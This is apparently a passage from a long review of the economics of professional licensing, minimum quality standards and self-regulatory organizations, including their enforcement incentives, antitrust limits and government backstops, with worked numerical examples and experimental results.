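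In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, a small, fixed number of people have the skill and anyone else can pretend to. Each practitioner can obtain a public but imperfect signal of skill, such as an exam grade or a completed apprenticeship. Customers pay less when they think a practitioner may be a charlatan, so on average they get what they pay for, and skilled practitioners bear the cost of the charlatans. A minimum standard raises the price for two reasons. It improves customers' odds of finding a skilled practitioner, which is worth the extra money, and it reduces competition, which gives them nothing in return. They prove that if skill is scarce enough, any standard stricter than the market's own lowers consumers' surplus and raises skilled practitioners' expected pay.

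Better information has a similar effect on consumers. Suppose 1,000 customers value a service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and 100 people can perform it. If customers can recognise those 100, the price rises to $900. The 100 customers who value the service most buy it and gain $50 each on average, or $5,000 in total. Now suppose customers can't tell who is skilled, 1,000 charlatans also offer the service, and the skilled practitioners have nothing better to do. With more sellers than customers, the price falls to zero. Each customer has a 1 in 11 chance of finding a skilled practitioner, so customers gain about $45,000 in total. Total surplus is still higher when customers can recognise skill, at $95,000, because practitioners then earn $90,000.

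Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that information raises total surplus but hurts consumers, while a minimum standard lowers both total surplus and consumer surplus. The second result conflicts with the earlier example, in which a moderate standard raised total surplus, because customers in their model can already see the signal on which the standard relies. The standard gives them no new information, and it excludes some skilled practitioners who had bad luck in the exam. In Leland's model, higher pay also attracts better doctors, whereas in Berk and van Binsbergen's everyone with the skill already offers the service, so a higher price attracts only charlatans.

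A profession's trade group doesn't always want a very strict standard, because it would exclude some of the group's members. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, the group tends to be strict where skill is rare and to tolerate charlatans where skill is more common and hard to verify. They see this pattern in medicine, which takes more than eight years of training after high school, and financial advice, which takes less than one. They concede that they can't tell from the data how many charlatans are in either profession.

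Their main model treats a charlatan as useless but harmless, whereas a bogus surgeon can harm patients. It also assumes that customers know how common charlatans are. If they don't, the price won't fall far enough to compensate them for the risk of hiring one. "Our key premise is that consumers aren't stupid," Berk told Simmons (2018), a writer for Stanford's business school. Berk does not call for ending medical licensing on the basis of one study, but he thinks anyone who defends a licence should have to show which of the model's assumptions fails.

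Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also limits Leland's conclusions. Leland assumed that better sellers give up more by staying in the market. If they give up less, perhaps because their talent has little use elsewhere, a fall in price drives out the worst sellers first, and a low standard may have nobody left to exclude. Metzger shows that in this case the market doesn't always supply too little quality or too much output, and licensing isn't always desirable. Metzger agrees with Leland that the lemons problem is widespread, but finds that it doesn't justify a minimum standard by itself. Compulsory education may not help either, even if it separates able candidates from the rest. The FTC (2014) took a similar position in testimony to Congress, accepting that licensing can protect health and safety but denying that this justifies every restriction.

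### When sellers choose too easy a test

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own test make it too easy. In the model, a seller who fails can still sell. Sellers don't know the quality of their goods until they test them, and some tests produce no result. A certificate shows which test the seller passed. If a seller has no certificate, buyers can't tell whether the seller failed or had no result, or which test the seller used.

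Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a quarter of tests produce no result, and buyers pay the average quality they expect. Sellers then choose a pass mark of 1/3, because any good better than 0.333 earns more with a certificate. Certified goods sell for 0.667 and uncertified goods for 0.333. But a good of quality 0.4 is much closer in value to the average uncertified good than to the average certified one, so prices would be more accurate if it failed. Prices are most accurate with a pass mark of 0.577.

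Sellers can't keep to that stricter test by themselves. If buyers expected it, uncertified goods would sell for 0.366. A seller who quietly switched to a test with a pass mark of 0.366 could get certificates for many more goods, and buyers would still mistake its failed goods for untested ones. It would earn an average of 0.517 per good instead of 0.5. But every seller would do the same, buyers would come to expect it, and the gain would disappear, leaving only the easy test in use.

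A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum pass mark. More accurate prices raise total surplus if they help the right buyers to buy. When testing is costly, a slightly higher pass mark also saves money, because fewer sellers find a test worthwhile. A monopoly certifier that charges a fee also raises the pass mark somewhat. In one of the paper's examples, the mark rises from 0.439 to 0.466, while the share of sellers who take the test falls from 47% to 30%.

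DeMarzo and colleagues suggest that the seller in their model could also represent a non-profit SRO that designs a voluntary certificate for its members. Members gain from an easy test only if buyers don't know how strict the test is when they see a good without a certificate. If everyone knows the pass mark, members earn 0.5 on average wherever the SRO sets it. The danger of too easy a test is therefore greatest with badges whose requirements few buyers know.

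The two models differ mainly in what happens to sellers who fail to meet the standard. In Leland's model, they must leave the market, which reduces supply and raises the price for the sellers who remain. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, they lose only the certificate, and every good is still sold. An industry that controls a compulsory licence therefore has a reason to set its standard too high, while one that awards an optional certificate lacks that reason and may set it too low.

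An industry may not want even a compulsory standard if buyers can already see quality. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, model two firms, one with a better product than the other. A minimum standard leads both to improve their products, cut their prices and sell more. Total welfare rises, but the firms' profits fall because their products have become more alike. If these firms could choose the standard themselves, they would set it too low or do without one.

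Firms also tend to choose too low a standard when it protects people outside the trade. Drug companies, for instance, use artificial DNA to develop medicines, but a terrorist could use it to make a weapon. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a 2012 working paper by the economist Sebastian v. Engelhardt and Maurer, models drug companies that decide how carefully their DNA suppliers must screen customers. The companies choose the standard that is best for society if suppliers are liable for all the harm a disaster would cause, because the price of DNA then includes that risk. If suppliers are liable for only part of the harm, the companies choose too low a standard.

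### Standards that keep out rivals

An established firm may care more about how a standard affects its competitors than about how it affects quality. Strict rules are a familiar barrier to competitors because the fixed costs of compliance weigh most heavily on small firms. In a 1999 model by Garvie, cited by v. Engelhardt and Maurer, electricity companies agree on a pollution standard, pay the fixed costs of meeting it, and then produce less and earn more.

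Their own model shows how a lax standard can have the same effect. In it, each DNA supplier bears an equal share of the expected cost of a disaster, however little it sells. A small firm may not sell enough to cover its share. Stricter screening makes each order more expensive but reduces the risk of disaster, so smaller firms can survive. An established supplier may therefore propose weak rules to keep smaller firms out. The paper's abstract says a high standard is the barrier, but its analysis shows that a low standard is. The paper illustrates this result with a graph but doesn't yet formally prove it.

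In the real artificial DNA industry, the established, mostly American suppliers proposed a weaker standard than a group of newer firms did, and the big drug companies chose the stricter one. The practical lesson for customers, according to v. Engelhardt and Maurer, is that newcomers would support a strict standard only if they could afford it. The episode fits their theory, but they also write that idealistic executives drove the industry's effort to set standards, which may explain the newcomers' position equally well.

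A large customer can sometimes settle a dispute over how strict the rules should be. It can refuse to buy from any supplier that doesn't apply the strict rules to all its orders, and suppliers may then find it more profitable to give up the customers who want weaker rules.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law lets competitors set standards together but restricts how they use them. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually judge joint standards by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to competition.

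In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers and refused to exempt the professions from the Sherman Act. Three years later, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, it considered an ethical rule that forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true, because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

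Blair and Durrance (2015) describe the argument in both cases as a claim that the public must bribe professionals not to do shoddy work. The argument has some support in economics, since in Kranton's model price competition can destroy the incentive to make good products. The law leaves exceptions on such grounds to Congress. In the engineers' case, however, the Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition. A standard that gives buyers information about quality is therefore much easier to defend than one that works by keeping prices up.

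*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the misuse of a legitimate standard. The society wrote safety codes for boilers, which many states and cities adopted. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees and helped prepare a letter suggesting that a new rival's device violated the code. The company then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the rival's device. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The ruling gives standards bodies a financial reason to watch the people who interpret their rules.

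State authority doesn't always protect a profession from antitrust law either. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop offering teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A wholly private body, such as the one the AI developers plan, could not claim this immunity. As the FTC (2017) told Congress, the Court saw a risk of self-dealing even where board members act in good faith. The teeth whiteners were in much the same position as the para-profession in the example, whose cheaper services cut the profession's revenue but raised total surplus.

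## Will a self-regulator enforce its rules against its own members?

Antitrust law limits how an industry may use its standards, but it doesn't require the industry to look for members who break them. In Gehrig and Jost's model, a club polices its members whenever cheating would cost the others more than the checks do. A self-regulatory organization may police its members less than that, even when the checks cost them nothing, because weak enforcement lets members charge more. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows how this works in financial markets, where the US government has left part of the policing to bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange.

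### How weak enforcement raises fees

In the model, a client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. Only the agent sees how it turned out, so after a good result the agent can report a bad one, hand over the smaller sum and keep the difference. The SRO can check a report, at a cost, and fine an agent who lied. It announces beforehand what share of bad reports it will check, called the investigation probability, p. Agents then compete for clients, who can offer a success fee for reporting a good result.

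*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment based on this model, and the example here uses its numbers. An investment returns either 20 or 200, with equal probability. A check costs 10, which clients pay through a transaction fee. For simplicity, the example assumes that agents are risk-neutral, as in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008), and that they have no money of their own. The largest possible fine is then everything an agent has gained by cheating.

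An agent who sees 200 and reports 20 keeps 180 unless the SRO checks, so lying is worth (1 − p) × 180 on average. The agent will tell the truth only if honesty pays at least as well, which requires

success fee = (1 − p) × 180.

Half of all investments succeed, so an agent earns 90(1 − p) per client on average. Half of all reports are bad, so checks cost 5p per client. Out of an average return of 110, the client is left with

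110 − 90(1 − p) − 5p = 20 + 85p.

If the SRO checks every bad report, no success fee is necessary and the client's expected payoff is 105. If it checks none, agents take the whole gain from success and the client's expected payoff is 20.

Suppose every client could earn 54 elsewhere. An SRO that maximises its members' income will choose the lowest p that keeps the clients, which is 40%. The success fee is then 108, agents earn 54 on average, and clients also get 54, the same as they could earn elsewhere.

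Competition between agents doesn't bring the fee down. No client would hire an agent who offered to work for 60, because clients know that lying would be worth 108 to the agent. In an earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000) prove that if agents are risk-neutral, control over enforcement is equivalent to a monopoly. A cartel of agents would want the same fee of 108 and would check just often enough to keep its members honest at that fee. But a cartel has to agree on a price, which is illegal, while an SRO only has to check rarely, so a court has no fee schedule to strike down like the one in *Goldfarb*.

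Clients pay for the checks, so saving members money isn't the reason the SRO is lax. In this example, the success fee keeps every agent from cheating, so a small number of fraud cases is poor evidence that an SRO is serving clients well.

### What limits the laxity

Clients leave if they can do better elsewhere. If their alternative is worth 71 instead of 54, the SRO has to check 60% of bad reports, and its members' average income falls from 54 to 36. If the alternative is worth less than 20, the SRO doesn't have to check any, because clients would still come even if agents reported every investment as a failure. A profession with a legal monopoly therefore has less reason to police itself than one whose clients can go elsewhere. The threat of clients leaving also doesn't protect people who are harmed by a trade but take no part in it, since they have no business to take elsewhere.

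Real clients have different alternatives. Van Koten and Ortmann assume the values of these alternatives are spread evenly from 5 to 105, which gives the following results. The last two columns are averages over all potential clients, including those who stay away.

| | Bad reports checked | Success fee | Client's expected income | Clients who invest | Members' income | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
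| No checks | 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| SRO's choice | 41% | 106 | 55 | 50% | 26.5 | 39.0 |
| Best for total surplus | 94% | 11 | 100 | 95% | 5.3 | 50.2 |
| Clients' choice | 100% | 0 | 105 | 100% | 0 | 50.0 |

The SRO checks some reports, because without checks its members would lose too many clients. But half of the clients still stay away. Their alternatives are worth at most 105, while the investment is worth about 108 to client and agent together after the cost of checks, so each client who stays away reduces total surplus.

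Van Koten and Ortmann assume that agents dislike risk, which changes the numbers slightly. In the eight versions they calculate, an SRO acting alone checks 30% to 37% of bad reports. A government acting alone on clients' behalf would check 54% to 94%, even though each of its checks costs 2 to 5.5 times as much. The mere threat of government checks can also make an SRO stricter.

DeMarzo and colleagues found that an SRO might investigate less when investigations become cheaper. Suppose again that every client can earn 54 elsewhere. If a check costs 40, the SRO has to check 49% of bad reports to keep clients, but if it costs 10, the SRO has to check only 40%. The lower cost would leave clients with more money, so the SRO can check less often, let the success fee rise and still keep them. Industry bodies may well be able to investigate more cheaply than a government, as their supporters argue,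 but they won't necessarily investigate more.

### Why an SRO may hide what it finds

The clients in this model know how often the SRO checks. The economist Javier Núñez instead models customers who never learn the quality of what they bought and see only the fraud that the SRO chooses to expose. *A model of self-regulation* (2001), the first published version of his model, finds that an SRO has little incentive to look for fraud or expose it.

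Customers may take an exposed fraud as a sign that the SRO is vigilant or that the industry is full of cheats. A vigilant SRO catches a larger share of cheats, but it also deters cheating, so it has fewer to catch. Exposure therefore improves an SRO's reputation only if a vigilant SRO is more likely to find fraud than a lax one (Lima and Núñez 2015, *Does self-regulation work?*).

Suppose that under a vigilant SRO 10% of members cheat and the SRO catches 60% of them, so it finds fraud in 6% of its members. Under a lax SRO, 60% of members cheat. If the lax SRO catches 20% of them, it finds fraud in 12% of its members. Customers who initially thought the two types equally likely should then respond to an exposed fraud by lowering their estimate of the chance that their SRO is vigilant from 50% to 33%. But if the lax SRO catches only 5% of its cheats, it finds fraud in 3% of its members, and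 customers should raise their estimate to 67%.

A self-regulator hides the misconduct it finds when exposing it would damage the self-regulator's reputation. It then gains nothing by investigating, and members cheat freely once they know this. Exposing one member can also lower customers' opinion of the others, which gives the self-regulator another reason to stay silent.

Lima and Núñez tested the argument on students at the University of Chile. Some played an organisation that was either vigilant or lax, and others played the public. An organisation that found fraud among its members decided whether to disclose it. It earned money if the public judged it vigilant, and the public earned money for judging correctly. In some sessions vigilant organisations found fraud 80% of the time and lax ones 20%, and in others the experimenters reversed the odds. Of the 204 students, 132 played a version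 that described the game as self-regulation, and their organisations disclosed the following shares of the fraud they found.

| | Players knew the odds | Players did not know the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant type likelier to find fraud | 88% | 73% |
| Lax type likelier to find fraud | 35% | 50% |

Players who knew the odds behaved much as the theory predicts. When the vigilant type was more likely to find fraud, the public judged the organisation vigilant 84% of the time after a disclosure. With the odds reversed, it did so only 21% of the time. Players who did not know the odds disclosed 75% of frauds in the first six rounds whatever the odds were, and the public had no settled view of what a disclosure meant. Real customers are unlikely to know the odds either, and Lima and Núñez conclude that the reputational incentives may be "inherently ambiguous and weak". Because chance decided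 whether players found fraud, the experiment tested only whether they would disclose it, not whether an SRO would make the effort to look for it.

That effort is the subject of an older paper by the same economist. Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, supposes that customers permanently cut their purchases after any scandal, whatever it implies about the SRO. Hiding fraud is then always the SRO's best choice. It will try to prevent fraud only if there is some chance, γ, that a fraud it has discovered leaks out anyway. Let a and b be the chances that a lax and a vigilant SRO, respectively, discover fraud in a given period, and let δ be the value today of one unit of money next period. Vigilance can pay only if its extra cost, as a share of the income the SRO would lose in each period after a scandal, is less than

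δγ(a − b) / (1 − δ + δγa).

If δ is 0.9, a is 30% and b is 10%, this limit is 38% when half of discovered frauds leak, 14% when a tenth leak and zero when none do.

This condition holds only if a lax SRO discovers more fraud than a vigilant one, but exposing fraud improves an SRO's reputation only if the vigilant one discovers more. If vigilance mainly prevents fraud, a vigilant SRO benefits because it finds less fraud that could leak, but it gets no credit for exposing the fraud it does find. If vigilance mainly uncovers fraud, an SRO can gain from exposing it, but one that intends to keep quiet is safer not looking, because any fraud it finds could leak.

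Even when an SRO would benefit from exposing a member's fraud, the member may be able to bribe it to cover up the fraud. *Can self regulation work?* (Núñez, 2007) shows that this can happen when the member faces punishment from outside the industry. There is still more vigilance and less fraud than with no SRO, probably because a bribe costs the cheat money, as a fine would, and gives the SRO a reason to look for fraud. But in a related model, *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, fraud is likely to be higher than it would be if the SRO could not be bribed.

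### When investigations replace reputation

Clients can also protect themselves by dropping any agent whose results are poor. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares this reputational penalty with formal investigation. Dropping an agent costs the client nothing directly, but it also punishes honest agents who were unlucky. An investigation avoids this by punishing only agents who cheated, but it costs money.

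An honest agent who has had a run of bad luck would much prefer an investigation to losing the client. Agents therefore have a reason to form a self-regulatory organization that investigates, even if their clients would not have chosen one. DeMarzo and colleagues find that its investigations can displace reputational penalties, which benefits agents and harms clients.

This seems to conflict with Núñez's finding that even a corrupt SRO reduces fraud. But customers in Núñez's model learn only what the SRO exposes. They don't see members' results, so they can't drop a member for poor ones, and there is no reputational penalty for the SRO to crowd out. An SRO is therefore more likely to help where customers learn little about individual members, because it may replace a check that already works where they can follow each member's results.

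### Does it matter who owns the self-regulator?

Brokers used to own the exchanges that policed them. Starting with the Stockholm exchange in the early 1990s, most of the world's big exchanges have become shareholder-owned companies, and many have kept their regulatory duties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its counterpart for futures markets and the International Monetary Fund all raised the concern that for-profit exchanges would spend too little on enforcement.

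Reiffen and Robe argue that an exchange owned by shareholders would spend more on enforcement than one owned by its member brokers. A member-owned exchange wants its brokers to earn high fees, so it chooses the weakest enforcement that clients will accept. Shareholders earn money from what the exchange charges for each trade, not from brokers' fees, and the exchange can charge more if clients pay brokers less. A shareholder-owned exchange therefore chooses the strictest enforcement that brokers will accept.

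In the earlier example, with clients who can earn 54 elsewhere, the two kinds of exchange compare as follows.

| | Member-owned | Shareholder-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports checked | 40% | 100% |
| Brokers' average income | 54 | 0 |
| Shareholders' profit per client | 0 | 51 |
| Client's income | 54 | 54 |

Clients are no better off with the stricter exchange, because it raises its trading charge enough to cancel out their gain. The extra checks cost 3 per client, so total surplus is slightly lower. If clients' alternatives are worth between 5 and 105, half of them invest and each expects 55 under either kind of owner. Ownership can therefore change how strictly an exchange polices its brokers without changing how well clients do.

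The difference in strictness may also be small. In Reiffen and Robe's numerical example, where brokers have some wealth to lose, a member-owned exchange checks 48% of bad reports and a shareholder-owned one checks 49%. They find a more important difference when some brokers are richer than others. A heavy fine lets the exchange check less often, but poorer brokers can't pay it in full, so they cheat anyway. When between 83% and 88% of brokers are rich, a shareholder-owned exchange prevents all cheating. A member-owned exchange also prevents all cheating if it serves its richer members, but tolerates the cheating if it serves the poorer ones.

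*Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* models citizens who regulate themselves out of altruism and finds that for-profit enforcement bodies are more aggressive than non-profit ones. *Regulation takes a back seat to business concerns* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a study of stock exchanges in several countries that had switched to for-profit ownership, is less encouraging.

Reiffen and Robe's result covers only the rules on how brokers treat their customers, such as the ban on trading ahead of a client's order, and not the rules for companies whose shares trade on the exchange. Those companies are the exchange's own customers, and a strict exchange may lose them to a rival. For this reason, Min and Jin, who collected 838 enforcement actions that stock exchanges took in 2019, question whether exchanges have an incentive to enforce their rules against listed companies. The number of actions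 can't settle that question without an estimate of how many violations there were.

### Designing an SRO that enforces its rules

A penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating by enough to allow for the cheats who aren't caught. In the example, lying brings in 180. If the SRO checks 40% of bad reports, only a penalty of 180/0.4, or 450, would keep agents honest without a success fee. Agents with no money could not pay that, but they could post a bond of 270 when they join, or risk losing a licence worth as much in future income.

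A heavier penalty doesn't help clients if the SRO still decides how often to check. If the penalty were 450 and clients could earn 54 elsewhere, the SRO would cut its checks from 40% of bad reports to about 15%. Clients would still get 54, and the members would keep the savings from fewer checks. For clients to benefit, someone other than the members has to control the number of checks as well as the size of the penalty.

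One way to do this is to change who sits on the board. With the range of clients in the earlier example, a board that cared only about members would check 41% of bad reports, while one that gave equal weight to clients and members would check 94%. The New York Stock Exchange adopted a structure that it said would keep its regulatory arm independent of its members and its commercial business, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Such a separation is weaker than it looks if the exchange still sets the regulator's budget because, as Reiffen and Robe point out, an exchange can underfund even an outside contractor.

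Making someone else pay for enforcement would not by itself make an SRO stricter, since clients already pay for it in the model. Earmarking the money for enforcement is more useful because it makes secret cuts less attractive. Once clients have agreed to their brokers' fees, a member-owned SRO can gain by checking less than it promised, which saves money and lets its members cheat. A shareholder-owned SRO would gain only the money saved. Reiffen and Robe suggest that the government review an SRO's enforcement budget and then monitor its actual spending.

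Requiring an SRO to publish its findings would stop it from hiding fraud it has found, but it could still avoid a scandal by not looking. It should therefore also publish how many cases it examined, so that customers can judge its vigilance instead of guessing from the number of scandals. In the example of the SRO that fears leaks, even when half of discovered frauds leaked, vigilance could be worthwhile only if its extra cost was below 38% of the income at stake. If customers could see how vigilant the SRO was, that limit would rise to 90%.

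The published figures would have to be true, but Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, notes that outsiders can often observe how strict a self-regulatory organization (SRO) was only after the event, so it can announce more checks than it carries out. He recommends light government oversight of the SRO, limited to verifying that it carries out its announced policies and punishing it if it doesn't.

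## Does the threat of government action make self-regulation work?

A government backstop is the state's power, used or only threatened, to step in when self-regulation falls short. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that answers only to its members checks fewer of their reports than clients would like. DeMarzo and colleagues found that the SRO becomes stricter when the government can add its own checks, and that the government may then never have to make any.

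### Why the government may never have to act

In the model, the SRO moves first and sets the share of bad reports it will check. The government sees this and decides how many more to check. It doesn't repeat the SRO's work, so the total share checked is the sum of the two. The government wants clients to do as well as possible, but clients pay for both sets of checks. The government's checks cost more than the SRO's because it has less access to information.

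The government aims for the total amount of checking that is best for clients, and it does whatever checking the self-regulatory organization (SRO) leaves undone. If the SRO is lax, it therefore shifts checking to the government without reducing the total. Its members then lose business, because the extra cost drives clients away. The SRO does best to check as much as the government would have done alone, which leaves the government nothing to add.

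Van Koten and Ortmann calculate predictions for their experiment. In their baseline version, an investment returns 20 or 200, but it succeeds only a quarter of the time. Agents dislike risk, a check by the self-regulatory organization (SRO) costs 10, and a government check costs 40. Left to itself, the SRO would check 32% of bad reports. The government's best rate is 1 − c/120, where c is the cost of a government check, so it would check 67%. At that rate, a client expects about 55 and half of potential clients invest if the SRO does the checking, compared with 40 and 35% if the government does it.

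Each body can choose no checks, a low rate (32%) or a high rate (67%). Each cell below shows what the SRO's members get from their fees, followed by what clients gain over their alternatives. The two numbers are on different scales, so their sum has no meaning.

| | Government: none | Government: low | Government: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO: none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO: low | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
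| SRO: high | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

The SRO has to anticipate the government's response. If it chooses none, the government's best response is high, and members get 8. If it chooses low, the government adds a low rate of its own, and members get 10. If it chooses high, the government does nothing, and members get 11. So the SRO chooses high, and the outcome is (11, 13). Without the threat of government action, it would have chosen low, and the outcome would have been (17, 7).

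The threat is weaker when the government is less efficient at checking. If its checks cost 55 each, it would choose a checking rate of 54%, and an SRO that matched this rate would end up at (14, 11). If they cost more than about 80 each, the threat would have no effect, because the government would check less than the SRO does on its own.

### When the SRO's effort is hidden

All this depends on the government seeing what the SRO does before it makes its own decision. Van Koten also considers an SRO that can announce one rate and apply another. If the government believes a promise of the high rate and leaves the checking to the SRO, the SRO does better to apply the low rate, which raises its members' payoff from 11 to 17 and cuts clients' gain from 13 to 7. A government that expects this does the checking itself. Any checks the SRO added would then leave its members with nothing, so it stops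 checking.

The result is (8, 6), the only pure equilibrium in the table, meaning the only pair of definite choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Having the government announce its rate first and keep its word doesn't help, because the SRO still leaves all the work to the government.

Both sides do worse than at (11, 13). In this example they also do worse than with no government backstop, where the SRO would choose low and the result would be (17, 7). Clients would be slightly better off if the government could promise never to intervene. That isn't always so. In a version where half of all investments succeed, clients gain 37 when the government does all the checking and 23 when an unsupervised SRO does.

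### Two experiments in Prague

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the first situation, in which the government sees the SRO's choice, on 168 people at the University of Economics in Prague in 2011. Half played the SRO and half played the government for ten rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each round from a small group. The instructions used neutral language, so players saw only a table of earnings. Besides the baseline, they ran a version in which investments succeeded half the time, one with six options instead of three, and one that showed the choices as a tree.

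In the early rounds, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the choices the theory predicts. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% expected if both players had chosen at random from three options. Players in the government's role found their task easy, and by the end more than 90% chose their best reply. Those in the SRO's role had to predict that reply, and by the end 50% to 90% of them made the right choice, depending on the version. Mistakes cost players little money. In the baseline, an SRO that chose low instead of high got 10 instead of 11, a loss of two Czech crowns in a session that paid about 360.

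Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the experiment supports the theory, but the support for pre-emption is weaker than the total of 168 players suggests, because pre-emption was the only predicted outcome for just 72 of them. Players learned fastest in the version where investments succeed half the time, but with three options, the predicted outcome there was for both bodies to choose low, so the SRO was not pre-empting anything. The six-option version also had a second equilibrium in which both bodies did some checking.

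Van Koten then ran the same game with both sides choosing at the same time. This experiment had 216 players in nine sessions, six in 2011 and three in 2018, and covered the baseline, the version with more successful investments and the one with six options. Again, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome, with the SRO doing nothing and the government doing the work, in the first three rounds. In the last few rounds, 75% to 85% did, and choices that would have maximised the two sides' combined earnings had almost disappeared.

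The bad outcome therefore became more firmly established than the good one had. A likely reason is that reaching it takes less foresight. An SRO player who has seen the government check heavily for a few rounds can learn to stop checking without working out anyone's reasoning.

Neither experiment included clients or agents. The experimenters built their responses into the payoffs instead. The players also knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other side. Real governments rarely know that about an industry, and their officials may have goals other than clients' welfare. The experiments show that people can reach these outcomes when they face the incentives the theory assumes, but they can't show whether real governments and industries face those incentives.

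### Checking the SRO instead of its members

The light meta-regulation that Van Koten recommends would make the SRO's announcement believable. The government could then respond to it, and the SRO would again have a reason to choose the high rate.

In the table, an SRO that promises the high rate of checks but applies the low one gains 6, so the expected penalty for breaking the promise must exceed 6. If an audit would expose the deception only one time in three, the penalty itself must exceed 18. Auditing the SRO could still be much cheaper than having the government check members itself. At the high rate, government checks cost about 20 per client and the SRO's cost 5, which leaves about 15 per client for auditing one organisation.

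Van Koten mentions reputation as another possible solution but doesn't pursue it. Suppose the government learns each year's true rate at the end of the year and takes over permanently if the SRO has cheated. An SRO that cheats then earns 17 in the first year and 8 in every later year, while an honest SRO earns 11 every year. The SRO does better by being honest if income next year is worth at least two-thirds of the same income today. If the government takes three years to learn the true rate, the SRO can cheat for three years before the takeover, and next year's income has to be worth at least 87% of today's for honesty to be the better choice. So even an audit that carries no penalty is useful if it reveals the true rate sooner.

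In practice, governments disagree about how closely to supervise self-regulatory organizations (SROs). A supervisor that dictates an SRO's priorities takes away the flexibility that was one of the reasons for having an SRO. Auditing only whether the SRO checks firms as often as it announced preserves that flexibility, but gives the government no say over whether the announced rate was high enough. In the model, the government can respond to a low announced rate by adding its own checks. If the government has no inspectors, a truthful SRO can announce a low rate and keep to it.

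American securities regulation combines both powers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can also act against brokers directly. According to Hammond (2016), FINRA had nearly 4,000 member firms with 639,680 brokers, and its penalties for 2015 came to $95.1 million in fines and over $96 million in restitution. FINRA does punish its members, then, but we can't tell from these totals how much of its strictness is due to the commission, since nobody can observe what FINRA would do without it.

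### Holding prices down to avoid a law

Even without inspectors, a government can threaten to pass a law. For example, JUUL, which makes nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. Malhotra (2019) argues that it did so to head off a ban on all flavours or on all shop sales.

Amihai Glazer and Henry McMillan modelled this kind of restraint in 1992 for a monopolist that sets its price under the threat of price regulation. Saglam's *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (2018) restates their argument. Any legislator can introduce a bill to regulate the firm. Every legislator gains B if someone introduces the bill, but whoever does so loses K, so each would prefer someone else to do it.

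In equilibrium, each legislator is indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting is worth B − K. Waiting is worth B if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does. The two are equal when the chance that nobody else acts is K/B. With N legislators, the chance that at least one introduces a bill is therefore

1 − (K/B)^(N/(N − 1)),

which is close to 1 − K/B when N is large.

The benefit of regulation to society, B, is smaller if the firm's price is already low. Suppose that K, the effort it takes a legislator to introduce a bill, is 2, and that B is 8 when the firm charges the full monopoly price. The chance of a bill is then about 75%. It falls to 50% if the firm lowers its price enough to halve B, and if B falls to 2, no legislator will introduce a bill. The firm gives up some profit now for a better chance of escaping regulation later. Glazer and McMillan showed that the firm's price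 is always lower than it would be without the threat, though the firm may prefer to accept some risk of a bill.

Their model assumes that legislators know the firm's costs, whereas Saglam assumes that only the firm does. In his model, the firm is threatened with a regulatory scheme designed by David Baron and Roger Myerson, under which it reports its cost and receives a price and a subsidy that make honest reporting worthwhile. A firm with low costs could claim to have high ones, so the scheme has to leave it some profit to discourage this. A firm with the highest possible cost cannot overstate it, so the scheme leaves it no profit.

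In Saglam's 100,000 simulations, the firm always charged less than the monopoly price, but how much less depended on its costs. A firm with low costs may barely lower its price. A high-cost firm may charge even less than a regulator would have allowed, because the regulatory scheme sets such a firm's price above its cost. For example, if costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 and the firm's profit counts half as much as consumers' gains, a firm with a cost of 1.9 would get a regulated price of 2.1.

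The pattern probably arises because the high-cost firm has the most to fear from regulation, which would leave it with almost no profit. This is unfortunate for consumers because the threat has the least effect where the gap between price and cost is widest. In the long run, however, consumers and the firm are each nearly as well off under self-regulation as they would be if the government regulated the firm from the start.

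In these simulations, the firm lowers its price further when laws are harder to pass, perhaps because a modest cut is enough to remove most of the risk. Consumers gain at first, but they lose over time because the regulation that would have helped them more becomes less likely. A low price therefore doesn't always mean that the threat of regulation is strong.

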